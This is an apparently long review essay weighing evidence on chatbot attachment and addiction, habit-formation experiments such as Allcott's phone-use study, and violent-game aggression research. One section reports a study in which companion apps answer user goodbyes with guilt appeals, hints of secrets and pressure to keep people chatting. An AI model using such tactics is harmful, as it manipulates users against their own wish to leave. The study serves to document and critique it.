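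A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, comes closest to a skeptical verdict on chatbots. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots to see whether any had established attachment in the psychological sense, in which a person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. The studies did not establish this kind of attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. In a typical finding, 90% of surveyed students who used the companion app Replika reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot.

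The review is weaker than a systematic one. The records of the original search no longer exist, so the reviewers checked each source again, dropped two and added one they had missed. They don't claim the list is complete, and its coverage ends in 2025. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reached a similar view of the evidence, rating 16 of 22 empirical studies as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate. That synthesis also lacks full search records, and Yan did all the rating alone.

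Research that fails to establish addiction doesn't rule it out, and some researchers who have read users' posts are convinced that it exists. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analyzed 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The teenagers described conflict, withdrawal, tolerance, relapse and using characters to manage their moods, as well as lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, go further and sort users' accounts into escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". According to their university's article *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026), the addictive patterns are affecting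 people's daily lives, and chatbot design could be partly to blame.

The Reddit study can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess", "craving" and "quit", which selected for posts that sound like addiction. The posts came from 291 accounts on a forum with more than 2.5 million members. But they do give the order of events, which the scales don't. When a teenager describes quitting, feeling terrible and coming back, the post describes withdrawal and relapse more directly than a rating of 4 out of 5 can.

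I don't think the two sides contradict each other much. Impram and Szabo's team asked whether studies had demonstrated a disorder, while the Reddit researchers asked whether some teenagers' descriptions fit the pattern of one, so both answers can be right. As evidence about offline behavior, the teenagers' reports are first-person case reports and have the same weaknesses as the lawsuits. They mostly suggest displacement, since lost sleep is what one would expect from hours of chatting at night.

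Some teenagers reportedly cut back on heavy use of Character.AI after re-engaging with life offline. If this is common, heavy users will have fewer friends than light users partly because people who make friends stop being heavy users.

### Following the same people over time

That problem is called reverse causation, meaning the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. A single survey can't rule it out, but a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can help if researchers make the right comparison.

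Suppose Ana talks to an AI character for two hours a day and sees friends once a week, while Ben talks to one for ten minutes a day and sees friends four times a week. A between-person comparison of Ana and Ben mixes any effect of the app with everything else that differs between them. A within-person comparison tests whether Ana sees her friends less in months when she uses the app more than she usually does. Her shyness and the town she lives in are much the same from month to month, so they can't explain a difference. If she sees her friends once a week regardless of how much she uses the app, the gap between her and Ben probably has another cause.

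A within-person comparison requires measuring both AI use and offline behavior at least twice. In the year-long Character.AI panel by Zhang and colleagues, participants reported their time with other people only once, so the finding that more intensive users spent less time with others is a between-person comparison.

The researchers built a model in which chatbot use lowers well-being by reducing human contact. It multiplies the steps together. Each SD of intensity at follow-up went with 0.17 SD less time with others, and each SD of time with others went with 0.14 SD higher well-being on a six-question scale. The product is

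−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD.

Companionship use, measured from people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot, gave almost the same result (−0.14 × 0.15). If these associations were causal, one SD more use would move a person from the median to about the 49th percentile of well-being through this route. That is a tiny change, although the people who wrote the Reddit posts might be affected far more than average.

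But the numbers may not reflect cause and effect. The researchers measured use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of the steps is their assumption. The same correlations would appear if people became unhappy, then saw fewer people and turned to an AI character. The model adjusts for well-being a year earlier, which helps account for long-standing unhappiness but not for unhappiness that began in between.

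A more telling test is whether use at the start predicts well-being a year later. The direct association was −0.03 SD and could easily have been chance (p = 0.51). The researchers did find an indirect link, also −0.03 SD, in which early heavy users tended to remain heavy users and heavy users at follow-up had lower well-being. But this link again relies on comparing use and well-being measured in the same survey. To check for this problem, the researchers simulated use at points between the two waves. The association stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start and less to use at follow-up. We'd expect that if current use matters most, but also if current unhappiness drives current use.

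The measures are also rough. People reported their time with others on a scale whose top answer was "more than 3 hours per day". Anyone who works in a busy office would probably choose that answer whether or not they had stopped seeing friends in the evening. Only one of the seven questions in the intensity score was about time. Others asked about feelings, such as whether people were proud of using chatbots or would be sorry to lose them.

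Dropout is another problem. Of the people in the first survey, 62.9% didn't take the second, and those who returned were different from those who didn't. Most of those who didn't return had left Prolific, the website that recruited them, so the researchers couldn't contact them.

| | Everyone at baseline (1,182) | Those who returned (439) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| Men | 48.1% | 41.2% |
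| Single | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| Satisfied with life (1 to 7) | 4.99 | 4.41 |
| Sense of belonging (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 3.82 |

Single people and people whose well-being was already lower at the start were more likely to return for the later wave, so this table doesn't show that a year on Character.AI breaks up couples or makes people unhappy. Some of the fall in satisfaction may be real, but we can't tell how much from the averages. Less intensive users were also more likely to return, so a drop in average use between the waves wouldn't show that people had cut down.

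Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout with a standard method developed by the economist James Heckman. They first used each person's baseline answers and number of successfully completed Prolific tasks to estimate their chance of returning. They then added a term to the main model that accounts for how unlikely each person's return was. The method works well if the number of completed tasks affects whether someone returns and has no other connection with the outcome. I doubt the second condition holds for time spent with others, since people who do hundreds of online surveys may well spend more time at home. I see a hint of this in the results, where people who returned despite a low estimated chance of doing so spent more time with others. If that extends to the people who never came back, the study lost many of its more sociable users.

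A quarter of those who returned, 108 people, said that they had stopped, and Zhang and colleagues gave them a score of zero for chatbot use. The paper describes them both as having stopped using chatbots and as having stopped using Character.AI. If the second description is right, someone who had moved to ChatGPT would count as a non-user. Either way, a quarter is a large share to quit a product that people worry is addictive, although the more intensive users were less likely to quit.

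*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is a second panel study with more waves, which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, it surveyed them four times, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. With four surveys, researchers can check whether a rise in someone's use comes before or after a rise in loneliness.

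Folk and Dunn's results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for social purposes predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, but the scoping review of chatbot harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found positive associations between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

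PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that Folk and Dunn suspect easy conversations with AI displace more rewarding ones with people. But people can feel lonelier while seeing their friends as often as before, so testing for displacement would require measuring how often people see their friends at every wave of the panel. Even then, a breakup in March could lead someone to talk to a chatbot in April and feel isolated in July. The chatbot use would come before the isolation, and researchers could easily mistake it for the cause.

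## Experiments that test whether use is habit-forming

Experiments on habit rely on random assignment to account for hidden causes, such as a breakup. But economists and psychologists define habit differently, and a product can be habit-forming by one definition and not the other.

Economists call a product habit-forming when past use raises the value of present use. The habit doesn't have to be mindless. Someone who has talked to a companion character for a year may get more out of tonight's conversation because the character remembers earlier ones, and someone who has learned to write good prompts gets more out of an image generator. Experiments test for this kind of habit by checking whether a change in use persists after the intervention that caused it ends.

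*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes habits as associations in memory between a context and a response. For example, seeing a phone on the bedside table can make a person think of using it, and they may do so even when the reward has faded. Experiments can test for habit by making the reward less appealing, leaving the cue in place, and checking whether people continue.

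Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, tested for habit by giving people stale or fresh popcorn. At the cinema, people who habitually ate popcorn there ate as much of the stale kind as of the fresh, and their hunger made little difference. They ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh when they were outside the cinema or had to use their non-dominant hand.

To test for habit in animals, researchers train an animal to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant. If the animal keeps pressing, they call the pressing a habit. In the human version, people press keys for two snacks, then eat one of them until they are sick of it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes an experimenter refilling a bowl of Fritos or M&Ms until the participant turned down more. One early experiment found that people kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted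 after three days of training, but not after one. Three later studies failed to reproduce the result.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Most of their 107 students then adjusted their responses, and the amount of training made no difference. The same problem arises when testing an app this way. Someone who keeps opening a chatbot after an update makes it worse may be responding to a cue, or may still like it well enough.

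### Paying people to use their phones less

In spring 2020 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that gave no hint that the study concerned phone use. Participants installed an app on their Android phones that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study followed Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day. The analysis covers 1,933 people.

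A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That works out to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Separately, 60% were randomly assigned a feature that let them set their own daily time limits. Because the two assignments were independent, the researchers could estimate the effect of each.

While the payments lasted, the paid group used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the unpaid group, or 39% less. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Only about 6% of people dropped out after learning which group they were in, so dropout is a much smaller concern here than in the ChatGPT deactivation trial. The logs showed no detectable switch to other apps on the phone, and participants reported using the six services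 less on their other devices too.

The researchers announced the payments for reducing use three weeks early. Someone who understands that use is habit-forming should start cutting down before the payments begin, because a weaker habit will make the money easier to earn. In the second half of the waiting period, people cut back by about 2 minutes a day, while the researchers' model predicts 16 for someone who plans fully ahead. Yet when asked to forecast their own use, the same people correctly predicted that the reduction would outlast the payments, so they knew about the habit but took almost no account of it while waiting.

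### How persistence measures habit

The model behind these estimates has one central equation:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ* (*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ)

Here *t* numbers the three-week periods and *x*ₜ is how much someone uses the apps in period *t*. The habit stock, *s*ₜ, is a running total of past use in which older use counts for less. The share of the stock that carries over into the next period is *ρ* (rho), which lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model, a person's use is some base amount plus *λ* (lambda) times the stock, so *λ* is how many minutes of use each minute of habit stock adds.

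Suppose the base amount is 60 minutes a day, *ρ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.4. Someone who uses the apps for 100 minutes a day keeps doing so, since the stock stays at 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 and use stays at 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 100. A payment offered for only one period then cuts this person's use to 60 minutes during that period. The last column shows someone who also starts at 100 minutes but has no habit.

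| Period | Habit stock | Use with habit | Use without habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| During payment | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| First period after | 80 | 92 | 100 |
| Second period after | 86 | 94.4 | 100 |
| Third period after | 90.2 | 96.1 | 100 |

If use isn't habit-forming, it returns to 100 minutes as soon as the payment ends. If it is, a gap of 8 minutes remains between the groups, then shrinks to 5.6 and 3.9. A stable taste for the apps can't explain the gap, because the lottery gave both groups the same mix of tastes. The payment can't cause it directly, because the payment has ended.

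The gaps also reveal the two hidden numbers. The first gap divided by the original cut is 8/40 = 0.2, which equals *λ* × *ρ*. Dividing the second gap by the first and subtracting that result gives *ρ*: 5.6/8 − 0.2 = 0.5. So *λ* is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The same steps with the real figures give

*ρ* = 12.3/19.2 − 19.2/55.9 ≈ 0.30

and a *λ* of about 1.15. The estimates are loose. The 95% confidence interval for *ρ* runs from 0.11 to 0.49 and the one for *λ* from 0.61 to 3.31, though both of the gaps after payment are clearly different from zero.

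We can use these two numbers to estimate the fraction *h* in the earlier arithmetic about friends. Each extra minute of use adds *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) ≈ 0.43 minutes to the habit stock, summed over all later periods, and each minute of stock adds 1.15 minutes of use. So *h* is about 0.49, and an extra hour on these apps eventually leads to 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 2 hours of use, including the original hour.

The experiment shows that use persists but not why, because different explanations would produce the same curve. Allcott and colleagues list several possibilities: people may learn how to get more out of an app and forget when they stop, online friendships may lapse without upkeep, or cues may trigger use as the psychologists describe. Being paid to stay off Facebook for three weeks might also teach people that they don't miss it much.

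### Time limits and the 31 percent estimate

Habit alone isn't a problem for the user. Allcott and colleagues say in their 2026 brief that it could reflect learning or investment that benefits users. Harm comes from self-control problems, which lead people to use a product more than they would have chosen in advance. The time limits were meant to detect these problems.

People who use apps as much as they plan to have no reason to limit their future use. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and nobody earned anything by setting one. Even so, 89% of the people offered the limit feature set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Use among those offered the feature fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People in the control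 group, who had neither limits nor payments, kept underestimating their future app use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

The model represents the self-control problem as a temptation, an extra pull that acts only in the moment. The estimated pull is equivalent to $1.09 per hour, so a tax of that amount would reduce people's use to what they would have chosen beforehand.

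The paper's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24 minutes a day. Assuming the limits removed all temptation, temptation directly adds 24 minutes a day. Those minutes also strengthen the habit, which roughly doubles the effect in the long run to 48 minutes, or 31% of the average of 153.

The experiment measured about half of the 31%, and the rest came from the model. Doubling the measured effect assumes that people with limits gradually lose their habit. If so, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to self-control tools than to money. If limits don't weaken habits at all, the figure would be closer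 to 16%.

Other assumptions lower the estimate. Many people could postpone their limits, so the limits probably didn't remove all temptation, in which case its true effect is larger. Most of the paper's alternative calculations give figures above 31%. The model also assumes that use changes linearly with price, that the habit stock decays at a constant rate, and that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall and took part during the first months of the pandemic. Adjusting for their demographics raised the estimate.

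Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a law written for the average user would fit neither group.

In the model, use would fall by 75 minutes a day, or about half, if habit formation disappeared and temptation stayed. The share of use that comes from habit is therefore higher than 31%, which people sometimes misread as that share. But people are glad to have spent some of those 75 minutes. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest judging a design feature by whether users would choose, in advance, to do without it. Infinite scroll might fail that test while a good recommendation passes, though both keep people on the app for longer.

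### Persistence tests on chatbots

Social media in 2020 had no characters who remembered their users, so the size of the habit may not carry over to AI products. The nearest equivalent is the ChatGPT trial by Zhao and colleagues, whose usage records showed no significant difference between the groups two weeks after the break. Among participants in the fourteen-day group who shared their records, time on ChatGPT was 68 minutes lower in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it, or about 5 minutes a day. Without a comparison group, this drop would have looked like a weakened habit. People who join a study about giving up AI may cut down whichever group they are in.

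Newcomers to a companion app may not form a habit easily. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 22% of people assigned to talk to a chatbot said they continued after the study, compared with 62% of those assigned to play word games.

Neither result rules out a habit. The ChatGPT trial had usage records for about a sixth as many people as the phone study, so it could easily have missed a habit half as strong as the one for social media. The word-game comparison covers people whom researchers had told to use a chatbot, but the people most likely to form a habit are probably those who seek one out.

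### Goodbye messages and longer sessions

A company can also raise use without forming a habit, by making each session harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to play the user, sent 200 farewells to each of six apps, and sorted the replies by hand. On five of the apps, 37% of replies tried to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some appealed to guilt and others hinted at a secret. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never tried to keep the user from leaving.

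To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes. Each person then had to send a farewell and received one of six replies at random. After that they could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but hadn't told them they would. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people imagined getting one of these replies or a plainer neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale.

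| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The increase in engagement of up to 14 times reported in the paper's summary refers to messages sent after the hint. It means 14 times more messages than the neutral reply produced, or nearly 16 times as many. The same effect amounted to 82 extra seconds. If it were the same every night, it would add less than ten minutes a week.

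People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Those who got the hint were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they rated their enjoyment no higher. After the pushier replies, some people wrote back because they were angry. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and this looks like a small case of wanting without liking.

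The hint's effect isn't evidence of habit, since everything happened within one session. A follow-up experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that the effect doesn't depend on past use. They varied the length of the conversation before the farewell, and the hint worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. But ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar character is little exposure, and someone who has confided in a character for a year might find a guilt-inducing goodbye much harder to ignore.

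These messages could raise use for weeks if each longer session builds a habit, or lower it if users get annoyed and delete the app. The last column of the table suggests that the crudest messages annoy people, but participants were rating an imaginary app, and intentions predict behavior poorly. The hint did not have this effect, so a company would have the most reason to choose it. A summary of the work in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity did less to keep people talking when they saw the message as manipulative. Users might therefore learn to ignore such messages, which can't be observed in a single session.

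Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to keep talking. To test for habit, researchers would have to give each real user one kind of goodbye for several weeks, then switch everyone to the neutral kind and count how often they come back.

### What usage data leave out

The tests of habit in these experiments measure only use of the product. The app on participants' phones in the 2020 study recorded that Instagram was open, but not what was on the screen. Suppose two people form equally strong habits of talking to a chatbot for an hour every night. One chatbot keeps encouraging its user to call an old friend, and the other keeps telling its user that the friend can't be trusted. Their usage logs would be identical, and so would every estimate of *ρ* and *λ*. Carry-over depends on the difference between those conversations, so a large habit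 effect isn't evidence for or against it.

For displacement, the experiments provide only the multiplier, which is about two for social media. Estimating how many minutes with friends an hour of use displaces requires a study that measures time with friends.

Participants in the 2020 study also answered a few questions about life outside the apps. At the end of the three weeks of payments, the paid group reported better concentration and sleep on a combined measure. That may be displacement, but the improvement was self-reported, and it came from the cut in use, whether or not any habit had weakened. The ChatGPT trial found an offline effect without a detectable habit effect. Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group, but the two groups' logged use did not detectably differ.

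## Experiments and cohort studies on violent and sexual media

For decades, psychologists have studied whether violent television and games make people more aggressive, which is a form of carry-over. They have mostly ignored whether playing today makes people play more tomorrow, so their research has the opposite gap from the habit experiments. The dispute over these effects is the longest-running one about whether entertainment changes how people behave, and this research is the nearest available evidence on AI tools that generate violent or sexual images.

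### What the theories predict

Most researchers who think violent games raise aggression rely on the General Aggression Model, associated with the psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman. It combines several mechanisms with different predicted effects. Catharsis is an older, competing idea.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What people would do offline | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | A violent scene brings aggressive thoughts to mind | React more aggressively to a provocation | Within minutes of playing |
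| Arousal | Excitement left over from the game feels like anger | React more aggressively, even after an exciting game without violence | Until the excitement fades |
| Learned scripts | Players rehearse a sequence, such as answering an insult with a blow | Use the same sequence in real quarrels | Builds up over months and lasts after they stop playing |
| Desensitization | Repeated exposure makes suffering less upsetting | Hold back less, and help victims less | Builds up with exposure |
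| Catharsis | Fantasy violence lets people vent | Commit fewer aggressive acts | After playing |

Only scripts and desensitization would have much effect on someone's behavior on a day they hadn't played. The General Aggression Model links short-term and long-term effects by assuming that repeated priming gradually changes how people see the world. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) doubt this assumption because some research suggests that priming lasts less than five minutes.

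*Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* suggests that many players believe in catharsis because they mistake feeling better after a violent game for becoming less aggressive. Someone who feels calmer after an hour of playing isn't necessarily less likely to hit anyone, since an hour of any enjoyable game might feel the same.

### How the laboratory experiments work

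A typical experiment assigns people to a violent or a nonviolent game, provokes them, and gives them a chance to hurt someone. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, ran an unusually careful version with male students:

1. Two students arrived together and went to separate rooms. If only one came, a member of the research team posed as the other.
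2. Each wrote a short essay on abortion, which he thought the other would judge.
3. Each played a modified version of the shooting game *Doom II* for 15 minutes. In the violent version he killed aliens, which exploded in gore. In the other he used a gadget like a remote control to send lost aliens home.
4. A research assistant showed him a harsh review of his essay, supposedly from the other student, with the comment "This is the stupidest thing I've ever read."
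5. He felt some painfully cold water for five seconds and then chose how long the other student would have to keep a fist in it, from 0 to 80 seconds.
6. The assistant announced that time had run out, so nobody had to do it, and asked him what he thought the study was about.

The choice in step 5 is a convenient proxy for the behavior that researchers care about. Students who had killed aliens did not choose longer times than students who had rescued them. Half the students in each group played a harder version in which the aliens fought back, and that made no difference either.

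Earlier experiments often compared games that differed in much more than violence, such as *Doom* and the slow puzzle game *Myst*. If *Doom* players were more aggressive afterward, competition or frustration with the controls might have been the cause. Hilgard and colleagues instead compared a violent and a less violent version of a game, keeping the controls and the aliens' movements the same. Players rated the violent version 5.3 out of 7 for violence and the other 2.2, so they did perceive the intended difference.

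Another problem is that students who guess a study's purpose may act as they think the researchers expect. The answers in step 6 showed that 114 of the 446 participants had worked out that the study was about games and aggression, so the researchers excluded them. They excluded another 57 for errors and missing data. The remaining 275 still gave the study a 94% chance of detecting an effect as large as earlier research had reported.

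### Noise blasts and flexible scoring

Most laboratory studies use noise instead of cold water. In the competitive reaction time task, participants think they are racing an opponent to press a button, but the opponent doesn't exist. Before each round, they set the loudness and length of a blast of noise that the opponent would hear after losing.

At the end of the task, a researcher has a loudness and a length setting for every round and no standard way of combining them. The score could be the average loudness, the loudness multiplied by the length, the setting in the first round alone, or the number of times someone chose the loudest settings. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) identified at least 13 scoring methods in published research. When Elson and colleagues applied them to data from three studies, the size and statistical significance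 of the results varied greatly. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) cites a later count of more than 155 methods in about 125 papers.

Suppose a game has no effect and a researcher tries all 13 methods. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive, so if they were independent, the chance that at least one would "work" would be

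1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49.

The scores overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. This can happen to honest researchers if they assume that whichever method gave a clear result is the most sensitive one.

Some evidence supports the task. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* reports that the task's relationship with personality traits varies only slightly with the scoring method, which suggests the noise settings capture something real about people. The worry about games remains, because a slight variation is enough to make a very weak effect publishable.

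Even a perfectly scored noise blast test is very different from a fight. The experimenter gives the participant a way to hurt someone, presents it as part of the study and protects him from retaliation. The participant never sees the other person suffer, and he can't apologize, argue or leave the room as he could in a real quarrel. The cold water test did seem to measure retaliation, since students who were more annoyed by the review chose longer times (r = 0.33). But choosing 20 extra seconds of cold water for a stranger who insulted your essay may have little to do with whether you'd punch someone outside a bar.

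Kühn and colleagues report that people played for a median of 15 minutes across the experiments in two large reviews. Researchers usually tested them immediately afterward, so a positive result might show only what happens in the first few minutes after someone stops playing.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses on violent games, which pool the results of many studies, mostly report a correlation, *r*, between exposure and aggression, or a similar coefficient. If *r* is 0, half of the teenagers who play violent games more than average will be in the more aggressive half of their age group. If *r* is 0.08, about 53 in 100 will be, and if it is 0.21, about 57.

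In *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), Anderson and colleagues pooled experiments, surveys and studies that followed people over time. They concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggressive behavior, thoughts and feelings, and for reduced empathy. They found little sign of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often.

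Hilgard (2016), in *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, reanalyzed the same data with newer methods and disagreed. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies in print will show larger effects than the big ones. Hilgard found this pattern in the experiments that Anderson and colleagues had rated best, and correcting for it sharply reduced the estimated effect. An experiment needs about 140 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the original estimate is right, but about 960 under one of the corrections. Anderson, Bushman and a colleague agreed in reply that selective publishing had distorted the evidence, but thought it had exaggerated the effect only modestly.

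Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and longtime critic of the theory, pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents in 2015 and judged the influence of games minimal. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, used only studies that followed young people for between three months and four years. They adjusted for how aggressive the participants were at the start and still found that violent games predicted later physical aggression. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) repeated that analysis with more studies in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*.

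| Analysis | Studies pooled | Effect on aggressive behavior (*r* or similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Short-term experiments | 0.21 |
| Hilgard and colleagues' reanalysis | The same experiments | Between 0.02 and 0.15 |
| Ferguson | 101 studies of children and adolescents | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues | 24 studies over time, more than 17,000 people | 0.11, or 0.08 with all controls |
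| Drummond and colleagues | 28 samples over time, about 21,000 people | 0.06, or 0.01 in the best-designed |

Without the laboratory experiments, the estimates are close together. In *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele examined how effects varied across studies in the meta-analyses of Anderson, Ferguson and Prescott. They concluded that all three imply that violent games raise aggression in the great majority of settings, but almost always by very little.

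Their critics replied, in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, that the three analyses aren't equally sound. This matters because the same small error repeated across many studies produces a small, consistent effect. Suppose children with less parental supervision fight more and also spend more time playing violent games. Every study that fails to measure supervision will then find a weak positive link between the games and fighting, and pooling 24 of them will make the link look more certain without showing that the games cause fighting.

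Drummond and colleagues tested whether weak methods explain the link. They gave each study a point for each of six good practices, such as using official ratings of a game's violence instead of asking players, and publishing the analysis plan in advance. Studies with higher scores found smaller effects. Studies whose introductions cited no research that conflicted with their hypothesis found an average effect of 0.11, compared with 0.03 for the rest, which suggests that researchers' expectations affect their results. Effects were also slightly smaller in studies that followed people for longer, which is hard to reconcile with harm that builds up over time.

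The figure of 0.01 for the best studies came from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight than the rest. Some of the practices counted as good could also hide a real effect. For example, studies got credit for asking a second person, such as a parent, but parents don't see most fights at school.

The two sides also disagree about how small an effect can be and still matter. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to matter, and report that one reviewer of their paper wanted a threshold of about 0.04 and another about 0.20. Scientific American notes that the 0.08 found by Prescott and colleagues would mean that violent games account for less than 1% of the variation in aggression, if they cause any of it. Mathur and VanderWeele answer that a tiny effect on each of many millions of players could add up. They're right if the effect is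 real, but bias can produce an apparent effect of 0.08 much more easily than one of 0.50.

In the official statement most often cited against violent games, a 2015 task force of the American Psychological Association linked them to aggression but did not find enough evidence to link them to delinquency or crime. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* pooled the task force's studies again and found a negligible link between the games and aggressive behavior.

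### Studies of habitual play

Przybylski and Weinstein studied the question in teenagers with a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers analyze any data. They asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds which games they had played most in the past month and for how long. A coder looked up whether each game carried the official European label for violence. Parents or carers separately rated the teenagers' behavior, answering questions such as whether they often fought with or bullied other children.

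The association between time spent on violent games and aggressive behavior was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. That interval excludes the 0.21 that Przybylski and Weinstein took from earlier surveys, but includes the 0.08 from the meta-analysis by Prescott and colleagues.

The result also depends on an adjustment. The correlation between violent play and the carers' ratings was 0.08 before Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers said they were, including whether they might hit someone who provoked them. The adjustment was right if aggressive teenagers choose violent games. But if violent games make teenagers aggressive, the teenagers' ratings of themselves would already include that effect, and adjusting for them would hide it. A single survey can't show which is true.

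Fixing the analysis in advance still had a clear benefit. Teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time playing games had noticeably worse ratings from their carers (a correlation of 0.25). Przybylski and Weinstein point out that researchers without a published plan could have presented this as their main finding.

A randomized trial avoids the problem of adjustment, and Kühn and colleagues ran one that lasted much longer than a laboratory session. They recruited 90 adults who rarely or never played video games. One group played *Grand Theft Auto V*, which rewards violence, for at least 30 minutes a day over eight weeks. A second group played *The Sims 3*, a game about running a household, and a third played nothing. The researchers tested everyone before and after the eight weeks, and again two months later.

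This design can help separate carry-over from displacement. The first two groups played for about the same time, 35 and 32 hours on average, so a difference between them would probably come from the content. A difference between the *Grand Theft Auto* group and the people who played nothing could come from carry-over or displacement.

Kühn and colleagues measured 52 outcomes, including aggression, empathy and impulsiveness, and made four comparisons for each, for a total of 208 tests. Chance alone would produce about 10 significant results. They found eight, of which only three were in the direction of harm, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

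This trial is good evidence against a large effect on adults. It can't rule out the small effects in the meta-analyses, because only 77 people completed the eight weeks and it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.16 or more. Every measure of aggression was a questionnaire or a computer task. The researchers excluded people with psychological problems, who may be the most vulnerable. The 52 outcomes didn't include later play, so a participant could have finished the trial with a strong new habit of playing without affecting the results.

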